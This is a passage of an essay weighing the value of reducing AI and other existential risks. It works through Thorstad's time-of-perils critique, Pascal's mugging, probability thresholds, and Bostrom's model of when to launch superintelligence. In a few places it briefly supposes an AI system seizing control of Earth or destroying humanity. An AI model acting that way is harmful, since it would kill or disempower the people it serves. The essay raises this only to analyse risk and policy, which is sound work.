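Thorstad concludes that mitigation has enormous value only if the dangerous period is short. This condition is demanding if the risk is 20% per century, because a civilisation would have almost no chance of surviving 50 such centuries. It is less demanding at 2%, where the chance of surviving that long is more than a third.

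He also doubts that the risk will fall far enough. Pessimists say the risk is high because new technology is so destructive, but future technology will probably be even more powerful. They need a reason to expect people to become much better at managing it, and he examines three possible reasons.

One suggestion is that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, and where he can make it precise, the effect looks too small. Suppose countries became so united that each acted for all of humanity. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so they would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as they do now. He thinks pessimists need a much larger change.

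Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic reason to expect risk to fall, which Thorstad considers among the best. As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Under some conditions, risk in Aschenbrenner's model first rises and then falls towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry pessimists most come from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, because a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The result also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the expense to others.

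The remaining suggestion is that people will settle other planets. That would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates that existential risk (the risk of extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) is about one in 10,000 per century from all natural sources combined, compared with one in six from all sources. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop an AI system able to take control of Earth.

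He addresses the possibility that AI itself ends the danger only in a footnote, where he says the question is too large for the paper. Harris summarised the paper for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, and a reader of that summary objected that advanced AI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Another reader replied that a single paper can't settle every dispute about AI, but agreed that this question deserved more than a footnote.

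The omission is serious here. Bostrom thinks risk might be very low once a civilisation has reached the limits of technology, partly because few dangerous inventions would be left to make and partly because superintelligent advisers could foresee threats. Somebody who puts AI risk at 1% because they expect superintelligent AI to be easy to control can use this argument, but somebody who chose that figure because they think such AI is impossible can't and has to rely on wisdom, wealth or space settlement instead.

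In the model, danger also recurs every century. But part of the risk from AI may come from the transition to a world with very powerful AI, rather than from living in that world. If people manage the transition safely, they may never have to repeat it, so AI risk could quite plausibly fall afterward. This gives no reason to expect the risk from everything else to fall to 0.01%.

### Smaller estimates of the future

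In a second paper, Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, gives further reasons to expect less from mitigation. (*Ethics* published it in 2024 without the "Three".)

The first correction is that Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, though it sounds small, refers to the risk over the whole billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. People alive now may be able to lower the risk in their own century, but they have little control over it in the ten million centuries that follow.

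Bostrom's example considers lowering risk by a millionth of a percentage point. In the century model, with a billion lives per century, making that reduction in this century alone saves 50 lives in expectation if the risk is 20% in every century, and 1,000 if it is 1%. Bostrom's figure was 100 million. His arithmetic is correct if risk in later centuries is close to zero, so the whole difference comes from the assumption that humanity would otherwise last.

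Thorstad next objects that studies of one danger often ignore the others. He takes a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that removes 1% of the risk from engineered diseases. If that risk is 2% per century, the original method puts the cost at 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Allowing for a total risk of 20% per century raises the cost to $50. If the programme works only in the present century, the cost is $250, well above the roughly $100 he thinks the best health charities need to save a year of life.

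Again, the programme is more cost-effective when the total risk is lower. If disease accounts for half a percentage point of that risk, the programme costs $1,000 per year of life saved when the total risk is 20%, but $50 when it is 1%.

His third correction is that Bostrom counts how many people Earth could support, but people may choose to have far fewer children than that would require. Demographers expect the population to peak this century and then decline. Thorstad reports a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Future people would then outnumber present people by about three to one, instead of a million to one. Reducing extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would save, in expectation, 8.2 million present lives and 20 to 30 million future ones.

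Projections over many centuries are fragile because they assume that no later generation will want larger families. Thorstad invites readers to remain uncertain, and also considers a much more optimistic future. In a model by Christian Tarsney, people wait a thousand years and then begin spreading through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light. On Tarsney's assumptions, spending on extinction risk does more good than spending on global health if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers also take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on, as Thorstad supposes, the threshold drops to about 0.15%. For somebody who expects a later risk of 1% per century, the better choice therefore depends on how quickly settlers move.

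Populations of digital minds might grow much faster than human populations, because people could program digital minds to value expansion. Thorstad notes that this could make the safety of digital minds more important than human safety, and leaves readers to judge that implication.

### Whether a 1% chance of a long future is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that Thorstad hasn't shown enough, because even if the time of perils hypothesis is unproven, or even improbable, a 1% chance of extremely high stakes still gives high stakes in expectation. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a similar point with Bostrom's larger number, arguing that if the estimate of 10⁵² future lives has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is still 10⁴⁸.

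We can test Chappell's point on the example in which some work halves a 2% risk. That work is worth 100v if later risk falls to 0.01% and 0.5v if later risk stays at 2%.

| Chance that later risk falls to 0.01% | Expected value of the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.51v |
| 1% | 1.5v |
| 10% | 10.5v |

A 1% chance triples the value, so two thirds of the total comes from a future the person considers very unlikely. Using only the most probable level of later risk would miss this, just as using a typical answer instead of the average did in the earlier example with three uncertain steps.

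Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects that nobody has justified giving the time of perils hypothesis a 1% chance. Its strongest versions claim that risk is 10% to 20% now, will fall rapidly within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and will then stay low without exception for a million or even a billion years. He thinks the chance that all of this is true could be far below 1%. We can also invent any number of terrible futures, such as one in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and we don't give each of those a 1% chance.

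He adds that such concessions accumulate. If we start with 10¹⁶ future lives and give each of three separate assumptions only a 1% chance of being true, the expected number falls to 10¹⁰, roughly the number of people already alive. Starting with 10⁵² leaves 10⁴⁶, which is still overwhelming unless some probabilities are too small to act on.

Chappell replied in the comments that he was explaining how expected value works and that his numbers were only illustrations. He thinks the time of perils is far more credible than endless carols, and points out that in his original paper Thorstad called the case for the time of perils inconclusive but did not argue that its probability was negligible. That seems a fair reading of the paper, which shows that mitigation has astronomical value only if risk later becomes very low, but does not show that the chance of such a fall is below 1%.

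A person with a low estimate also has less to prove. They don't need to believe that the present risk is 10% to 20%, and reaching 0.01% from 2% takes a 200-fold fall, compared with 2,000-fold from 20%. They still have to explain why the risk would stay that low for thousands of centuries.

### People who may never exist, and other minds

Some people think we have no duty to bring happy people into existence, so they regard extinction as bad only for those who die. On this view, later centuries don't count, and it makes no difference whether the time of perils is real. Only the value to present people counts, such as 8.2 million lives for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom says that on this view reducing the risk would be "very important but not" a completely dominating concern. He adds that if present people might live long enough to benefit from far better technology,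 holders of this view would also have to weigh safety against speed, since some present people would die of old age during a delay.

A compromise is to give future people some weight, but less than present people. The effect depends on how many future people there will be. At a weight of 1%, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives still count as much as 100 trillion present ones. The 25 billion in the middle of the demographic projection count as much as 250 million, which adds only about 3% to the present population.

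Some reasons to prevent extinction also don't depend on adding up lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that we owe some loyalty. We might also have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us. Someone who gives no weight to possible people can accept these reasons, but they don't produce a number like 10¹⁶.

The calculations so far have also set B, the value of the future if catastrophe happens, to zero in the report's main formula, on the assumption that the future contains nothing of value once humans are gone. That could be wrong. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, though Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, especially if the catastrophe also kills the great apes. Civilisations from elsewhere might settle the regions of space that humans would have reached. An AI system that destroyed humanity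 might also survive and create many other minds.

If those minds had lives as good as ours would have been, humanity's long-term future would no longer be a reason to prevent the catastrophe, although killing everyone now alive would still be terrible. If they had no conscious experience, the future could be rich and technologically advanced with nobody to enjoy it, and B would be close to zero after all.

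In intermediate cases, the value of the work falls only in proportion to how good the replacement future is. If the replacement were half as good as the human future, work worth 100v in the example would still be worth 50v. Its value would fall to 0.5v, the figure under constant risk, only if the replacement were 99.5% as good as the future we lost.

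## Probabilities too small to act on

On Bostrom's larger estimate of 10⁵² future lives, a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of saving humanity is worth a trillion lives in expectation. Hardly anyone would give up an evening for a chance that small. Philosophers call it Pascal's mugging when a tiny chance of an enormous benefit seems to oblige us to make a real sacrifice. People who think AI catastrophe is unlikely sometimes say that working to prevent it is such a case.

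### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007, and its best-known version is Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at perhaps one in 1,000, so he refuses. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value, which would be a good bet at those odds, but Pascal trusts the larger promise even less.

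The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet contains 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. The expected gain is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal always maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

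Paying the mugger seems absurd because he chooses the reward after hearing the probability and offers almost no evidence that he can deliver it. If Pascal had said one in 10³⁰, the mugger could have promised 10³² days, and anyone willing to name a large enough number could take everything Pascal owns in the same way. A small probability alone doesn't make paying absurd, since people sensibly insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen.

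*Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) recommends avoiding the mugging by believing the mugger less as he promises more. Pascal does this with the 2,000-fold offer but not with the magical one, where he gives a single probability for every promise. To be safe from all offers, he would have to lower his confidence at least as fast as the reward grows. It's easy to see why a promise of 10¹⁸ days is less credible than a promise of ten, but harder to see why it should be a hundred times less credible than a promise of 10¹⁶.

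Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, makes the story more like work on extinction. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that buying him a pint will save humanity from a plague, because the brewery also develops vaccines and is £2 short on its electricity bill. The descendant thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a one in a million chance that the pint will matter. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the pint saves ten lives in expectation. The stranger argues that even if humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early for some other reason, the pint saves a tenth of a life in expectation.

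The stranger adds that every ordinary choice carries risks like this. Someone driving to one grocery shop might hit a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. The descendant can invent an equally far-fetched danger for the other shop, but he has no reason to think the two chances are exactly equal. With so many lives at stake, a tiny difference between them would decide which shop he goes to.

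### Whether AI safety work is a mugging

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews left a conference on effective altruism at Google worried. People there had told him that even a minuscule chance of reducing AI risk outweighed fighting global poverty, because 10⁵² future people might exist. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) quotes his reply that, by the same reasoning, you should pay a wizard who demands $10 for a spell to prevent human extinction.

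He also doubted that anybody could estimate such small chances well enough to tell whether a $1,000 donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would lower the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ or by 10⁻⁶⁶. The first reduction would save 10³⁵ lives in expectation and the second practically none.

Alexander (2015) replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* that nobody should ever use a number like 10⁻⁶⁶. He imagines a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. This happens the day after a tied presidential election, and the researcher is carrying his second winning lottery ticket in a row. Alexander puts the chance of all this at about 10⁻⁶⁵, so anyone who assigns a donation a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of preventing catastrophe is claiming that it is even less likely to work than all these events are to happen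 together.

That rules out a probability of 10⁻⁶⁶, but it helps much less in choosing between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹⁷. Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* argues that Matthews gave reasons to be uncertain about AI research, but that being uncertain doesn't justify confidence in a probability near zero. A reader defended Matthews, arguing that we have no good evidence for a lower limit on the chance that a donation helps, and that the donation's value depends on that limit.

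Most advocates say they don't rely on tiny chances. MIRI called it a common misconception that the case for AI safety rests on a very small chance of disaster. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* (2026), the blogger Ozy Brennan describes asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade, and hearing answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%, but never one in a sextillion. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, and people reason about chances of that size all the time. Another advocate, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the argument only has to work for chances of 1% or 0.1%, and is much more sceptical of it at 10⁻¹⁰.

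Matthews did not invent the argument he criticised, since another person who attended the conference remembers hearing it too. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews 2026), he says he was wrong to dismiss AI as speculative. That admission is about how important the technology would become. Readers of his post were still arguing about a separate question, how much a donor or researcher can do to make it safer.

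### The chance of making the difference

A commenter under Brennan's essay, who works in AI safety, pointed out that even if the risk is substantial, a typical person's influence on it might be vanishingly small. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, explains why that matters. (He is also Shulman's co-author on the cost-benefit study described earlier.)

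Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time. If it lands heads, everyone goes to heaven, and if tails, everyone goes to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a one in a bajillion chance that he can, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. He also says this can't be a Pascal's mugging, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%.

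Suppose a coin flip will cause a catastrophe if it lands tails, and a stranger says he can make it land heads if you give him your wallet. The risk of catastrophe is 50%, but paying him makes a difference only if he is telling the truth and the coin would otherwise have landed tails. That probability is half the tiny chance that he is telling the truth, which is too small to justify paying. Likewise, an estimated 50% risk of AI catastrophe does not answer the objection that AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging, because the work might still have almost no chance of preventing the catastrophe.

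The same reasoning supports mitigation work by people with low estimates of the risk. A researcher who thinks the risk is 0.1%, and that their work has a one in a million chance of preventing catastrophe, has a much better case for that work than someone who thinks the risk is 50% and that their work has a one in a quadrillion chance. A low estimate makes the work a Pascal's mugging only when the estimate is tiny, such as 10⁻¹².

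Thornley thinks that most of his readers have a large enough chance of making a difference to justify acting, because they are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. Such connections are weak evidence of influence, since millions of people have them. But a one in a million chance would still be far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging stories.

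Readers of Thornley's essay noted that the debate is often about what governments should do rather than about one person's career. If the risk is high, one can fairly safely conclude that the United States government could reduce it, but not that a particular individual could.

Another reader objected that Thornley's stranger either helps or does nothing, whereas work on AI might cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Many people in the field think some respected projects increase the risk, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that we have to count both chances. If a project has a three in 10 million chance of averting catastrophe and a two in 10 million chance of causing it, it lowers the risk by a net one in 10 million. Small errors in either estimate could change whether the project appears to help or harm, and when both chances are tiny we have little hope of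 measuring the difference.

### Fanaticism, thresholds and bounded value

Some philosophers would pay the mugger if the promised reward were large enough relative to its probability. They accept fanaticism, the view that a gamble with any probability of success above zero is better than any guaranteed benefit if its finite reward is large enough. Anyone who maximises expected value and places no limit on how good an outcome can be has to accept it.

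Others would ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Nicholas Smith argues that no practical activity requires infinite precision, so a reasonable decision can leave out possibilities whose probability is below some tolerance. Bradley Monton also defends ignoring them, and thinks the threshold can differ from person to person.

One can also keep every probability but cap the value of any outcome. If no outcome can be more than a trillion times as good as one happy day, Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ chance is worth at most a ten-thousandth of a happy day, so he can refuse whatever the mugger promises.

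All these views have costs, as Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Their paper opens with a deathbed scene, which we can adapt as follows. You have a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he offers 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower than before. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 of them your chance of living at all is

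0.999^50,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻²²,

or about one in five sextillion.

If you think each swap is an improvement, and that a series of improvements must leave you better off, you have to prefer the last ticket to the guaranteed year. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless. If you would refuse one of the swaps no matter how many years the devil added, you are passing up a gain of any size to avoid a tiny increase in risk, which they call timid. The remaining option is a non-transitive ranking, in which each ticket is better than the one before but the last is worse than the first.

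Fanaticism is reckless. It also leads to strange choices in the St Petersburg game, in which you toss a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, but any prize you win is finite. So however much a fanatic had just won, they would pay to exchange it for another go.

Thresholds and bounded value are both timid. If chances below one in a million are ignored, a tiny change in probability can reverse a decision about billions of lives. If value is bounded, the worth of an extra happy life may depend on how many happy lives there have already been. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, argues that people who reject it can have to consider seemingly irrelevant facts, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt, before choosing between gambles that affect only the future. He thinks this is worse than being fanatical.

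Every known view has drawbacks of this kind, so it would be rash to rely on any one of them to dismiss all mitigation or to put it above everything else.

### What a threshold should apply to

Petra Kosonen has examined how people who ignore small probabilities should state their rule. If they ignore every outcome with a probability below some threshold, what they ignore depends on how finely they describe outcomes. For example, we could divide "humanity survives" into a billion possibilities that differ only in next year's weather, each with a probability below the threshold. A better rule ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, so dividing up the middle makes no difference.

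The value of mitigation work also depends on whether the threshold applies to the probability of catastrophe or to one person's chance of preventing it. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, the risk is 1%, and a researcher can lower it by one in 10 million, to 0.99999%. If the threshold applies to the probability of catastrophe, the work keeps its full expected value of 820 lives among people now alive, because the risk is far above one in a million with or without the work. If the threshold applies to the researcher's chance of preventing the catastrophe, the work's value drops to zero.

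The first version is more favorable to AI safety work, but it doesn't justify refusing Thornley's stranger. The probability that everyone goes to hell is about 50% whether or not you pay him, so you would have to count the tiny improvement he offers. Only the second version lets you refuse him on grounds of improbability, and it gives strange results when people work together.

Suppose 10,000 people together cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, with equal contributions. Each person's share could take 1,000 working days.

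| Who decides | Chance of making the difference | Lives saved in expectation | Above one in a million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 people | 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | Yes |
| A team of 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | Yes |
| One person | 1 in 10 million | 820 | No |
| One person, for one day | 1 in 10 billion | 0.82 | No |

If all 10,000 people applied the threshold to their own contributions, they would all stop, and an expected 8.2 million lives would be lost. But a director who applied it to the whole programme would tell them to continue. Any such threshold can lead to opposite decisions about the same work, depending on how we divide it.

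The same problem arises outside AI. The essay *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that the risk of injury from crossing a road without looking both ways is roughly eight in a million. Somebody who ignored risks below one in 100,000 would never look, and if they crossed one road a day for 60 years, they would have about a 16% chance of being injured. Pilots train for engine failures that most of them will never experience, although skipping one session would hardly change the chance of a crash.

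A defender of thresholds could apply them to whole policies or groups, but this needs a limit, or the mugger could ask for 10,000 wallets and claim the same exemption. A sensible test is whether the individual chances add up. The researchers' chances add up to one in 1,000, but 10,000 people who pay the mugger have no better joint chance of a reward than Pascal, because if he is lying to one of them he is lying to them all. AI safety work could resemble the mugging if it can succeed only when some very improbable assumption is true, since extra researchers wouldn't make that assumption any more likely.

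### Voting

People who defend AI safety work often compare it to voting. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the chance of casting the deciding vote at between 1/n and 10/n in an election with n voters, depending on how close it is. With 10 million voters, that is between one in 10 million and one in a million. Rob Wiblin, whom Carey quotes, puts a volunteer's chance of swinging an American presidential election at between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million.

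These chances can still be worth taking because elections affect so many people. If the better government is worth $300 to each of 330 million Americans, a one-in-10-million chance of electing it is worth $9,900. Wiblin says he has never heard anyone reject campaigning simply because it combines a low probability with a high payoff.

The comparison with voting shows that acting on a one in 10 million chance isn't absurd in itself. But we know that every vote for a candidate brings that candidate closer to winning, and we can estimate the chance of a near tie from past elections. Nobody has comparable evidence about how a year of AI safety research changes the risk of catastrophe, and some research may increase it. Voting may also help keep democracy going, a benefit that doesn't depend on breaking a tie.

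One reader of *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggested judging probabilities by how well evidence supports them as well as by their size. If good astronomical data showed that a telescope had a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, we could take that figure at face value. We should be much more suspicious of a one in a trillion figure that somebody made up, since it might be wrong by a factor of a million.

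The essay's author agreed about the evidence but preferred to reduce a doubtful estimate, perhaps by several factors of ten, and then use it as usual. That seems better than dismissing the estimate outright. If a researcher claims a one in 10,000 chance of averting the catastrophe and we divide it by 1,000 because the evidence is poor, the remaining one in 10 million chance still saves 820 people alive today in expectation.

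### Which low estimates these objections affect

Suppose, as before, that a programme removes a tenth of the baseline risk. Either a government decides on the whole programme, or one of 10,000 equal contributors decides whether to take part. The last column counts only people now alive.

| Baseline risk | Who decides | Chance of making the difference | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
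| 1% | Government | 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million |
| 1% | One contributor | 1 in 10 million | 820 |
| 0.001% | Government | 1 in a million | 8,200 |
| 0.001% | One contributor | 1 in 10 billion | 0.82 |

A government facing a 1% risk of AI catastrophe doesn't need the theory of tiny probabilities to evaluate a programme that would remove a tenth of that risk. The programme would have a one in 1,000 chance of preventing catastrophe, which is larger than many risks that governments already spend money on, and its benefit doesn't depend on there being 10¹⁶ future people. The government might still reject the programme because of what it would have to give up, or because it doubts that the programme would reduce the risk by that much.

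One person working to reduce a 1% risk is in roughly the same position as a voter in a large election, but with weaker evidence. A strict probability threshold would rule out this person's work, but it would also rule out a lot of cooperation that most of us think is worthwhile.

In the last row, by contrast, a person who spends years on a 0.001% risk can expect to save less than one present life, while a $4,000 donation to the malaria charity mentioned earlier saves about one. Ordinary expected value already favours the charity if we count only people now alive. Adding Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives raises the expected benefit of the work to a million lives, but nearly all of that benefit comes from multiplying a one in 10 billion chance, which nobody can check, by a population that may never exist. Someone who refuses to pay Pascal's mugger could reasonably reject this argument too.

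## What mitigation costs when the risk is low

Whether reducing a risk is worthwhile depends on what people give up for it, which is C in the formula for the value of mitigation. Research and safety testing mostly cost money. Delaying advanced AI also postpones any good it would do. Restrictions on who may build or use it take away some people's freedom and can leave the market to a few large companies.

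Suppose, as in earlier examples, that four measures would each remove a tenth of the baseline risk. If we count only people now alive and express C in lives, a measure is worth taking when the expected number of lives it saves is greater than C.

| Measure | C, in lives | Worth taking if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of research | 250,000 | 0.03% |
| Limits on access to the most capable systems | 2 million | 0.24% |
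| A year's delay to AI that would prevent a tenth of all deaths | 6.2 million | 0.75% |
| A year's delay to AI that would prevent all deaths | 62 million | 7.5% |

The figure for research is based on the number of lives the same money could save at the malaria charity's rate of one per $4,000. The figure for limits on access is only a guess, because there is no agreed way to convert lost freedom into lives.

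Someone whose estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe falls from 10% to 0.1% should stop supporting delays first, then limits on access, but should still support safety research. So a person with a low estimate can oppose a pause in AI development and support more spending on safety without contradiction.

The categories overlap in practice because safety tests also take time. If AI would prevent all deaths, delaying it by one week would lead to about 1.2 million deaths, as many as the charity could prevent with $4.7 billion.

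### A year's delay

About 0.75% of living people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a share s of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in the deaths of 0.75% × s of the population. A catastrophe would kill everyone, so the delay would save lives on balance among people now alive only if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.75 × s percentage points.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent (s) | Risk reduction needed | As a share of a 5% risk | As a share of a 0.5% risk |
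|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 points | 15% | More than all of it |
| 0.5 | 0.375 points | 7.5% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.075 points | 1.5% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 0.0075 points | 0.15% | 1.5% |

At a baseline risk of 0.5%, the delay cannot be worthwhile if AI would prevent every death, even if the delay removes the whole risk. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, the delay is worthwhile when it removes more than 15% of the risk. Somebody who is unsure what share of deaths AI would prevent (s) can use an average weighted by probability. For example, a 10% chance that AI prevents all deaths and a 90% chance that it prevents none give an s of 0.1.

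This example treats every death as an equal loss, but most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose AI would give everyone ten more years. The average person alive today can already expect about 40, so they would lose 50 years in a catastrophe, while someone who died during the delay would lose only the ten that AI would have added. The required reduction at s = 1 then falls from 0.75 points to 0.15. If AI reversed ageing, the old would have as much to gain as the young, and the required reduction would return to 0.75 points.

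Counting future generations also lowers the required reduction. If we add the 25 billion future people from the earlier demographic projection, the number of lives lost in a catastrophe is about four times as large, and the required reduction falls to 0.19 points. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, it is close to zero.

The example leaves out several other things:

- AI might make people healthier, richer or happier as well as longer-lived, which would make waiting more expensive.
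- Other dangers continue during a delay. If AI would end a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, the required reduction rises by 0.1 points.
- Ordinary medical research, or AI built only for medicine, might prevent some of the same deaths. In that case s should include only the deaths that more general AI is needed to prevent.
- A delay doesn't make AI safer by itself. Somebody has to use the time well.

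### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Bostrom's 2003 paper could justify delays of millions of years to make extinction less likely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches a very different answer because he counts only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to heart surgery that might kill a patient who will otherwise die of the disease.

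His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, life expectancy rises when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

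A reader objected that the model made a 97% risk acceptable. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy would rise, and that calling such a risk acceptable on that basis would be highly misleading. The reader also pointed out that the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. By the same logic, a 0.5% risk is no worse than killing 41 million people so that everyone else can live for centuries. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same.

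The choice between now and never also ignores the option of waiting until AI is safer. Bostrom's next model includes it. Safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people continue to die of other causes. If p is the risk at the start, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and k the rate at which the risk falls, the best time to wait is

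(1/k) × ln[p(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. These are some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with every year of life counting equally:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 1% | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | 8 months |
| 50% | None | 7 months | 2.6 years |
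| 90% | None | 8 months | 1.3 years |

In Bostrom's model, waiting at a starting risk of 1% is worthwhile only if safety work removes something like 99% of the risk per year, and then for less than two months. This result depends on the death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year because that rate, held constant, gives an average of 40 years left to live. The actual rate is about 0.75%, since most people alive are fairly young and will die later. The actual rate is what matters for a short delay, so the model overstates the loss from the first year of waiting by a factor of about three.

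If we put 0.75% into his formula, the best wait rises from seven months to about 2.4 years when the risk is 5% and half the risk is removed each year. When the risk is 1% and 90% is removed each year, the best wait rises from zero to about six months.

In Bostrom's refinements, caring less about distant years usually favours a longer wait, because centuries of extra life then count for less. Better quality of life after the launch favours a shorter one. People may also value the first extra decade of life more than the hundredth. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them immediately, and this caution lengthens the wait. Giving priority to the worst-off shortens it, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. At a starting risk of 1%, these refinements change little, and the usual advice is still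 to launch at once.

### Moving quickly, then pausing

When a pause happens may matter more than how long it lasts. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system and can study it directly, perhaps with its help. In his main example, research then removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months and 25% a year for the following year, after which progress slows further. The resulting strategy, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it widely.

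In his eight scenarios, the best pause is between zero and 3.6 months at a 5% risk, and always zero at 1%. But these results again rely on the high death rate and on assumptions about how much better life would be afterwards. We can do the same calculation with the simpler delay example. A pause of 3.6 months at the fastest rate removes about 30% of the risk.

| Baseline risk | Points removed | Points needed if s = 1 | Points needed if s = 0.1 |
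|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| 0.05% | 0.015 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |

So a well-timed pause could be worthwhile at a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI would prevent every death, and at 0.5% if it would prevent a tenth of them. At 0.05%, it would not be worthwhile in either case. The 70% figure is Bostrom's assumption, and nobody can measure it before such a system exists.

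A pause also gives developers time to find out whether their estimate is right. In another version of the model, the decision-maker doesn't know the starting risk and considers seven values between 1% and 99% equally likely. Repeated safety tests gradually reveal whether the system is dangerous. In seven of the eight scenarios, the decision-maker delays even a system with a true risk of 1% by an average of about four months to a year and a half, because they don't know at first that it is one of the safer ones. The seven values average 50%, so people who start with a low estimate have less reason to wait than this decision-maker does. But they would still gain from tests if there was a fair chance that their estimate was wrong.

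Bostrom lists many ways real pauses can go wrong that a waiting time doesn't capture. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Badly written rules may produce paperwork instead of safety. Computer hardware might continue to improve during the pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous jump when the pause ends. Rivals might keep developing AI anyway.

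A temporary pause could also become permanent. If AI would prevent every death, nearly everyone now alive would eventually lose their chance of a much longer life under a permanent ban. A 1% chance of such a ban adds about one percentage point to the risk reduction needed to justify the pause, which is more than the year's delay adds. Bostrom therefore prefers a pause in which a leading company uses up its own head start, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

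### Häggström's objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing towards superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although many people alive today care about them, and that the models measure how long and how well people would live but largely leave out what they want. If you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, Häggström thinks they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

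Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. He also suspects that Bostrom can disown the conclusion when critics attack it, by saying he was only exploring one point of view, while policymakers treat it as advice.

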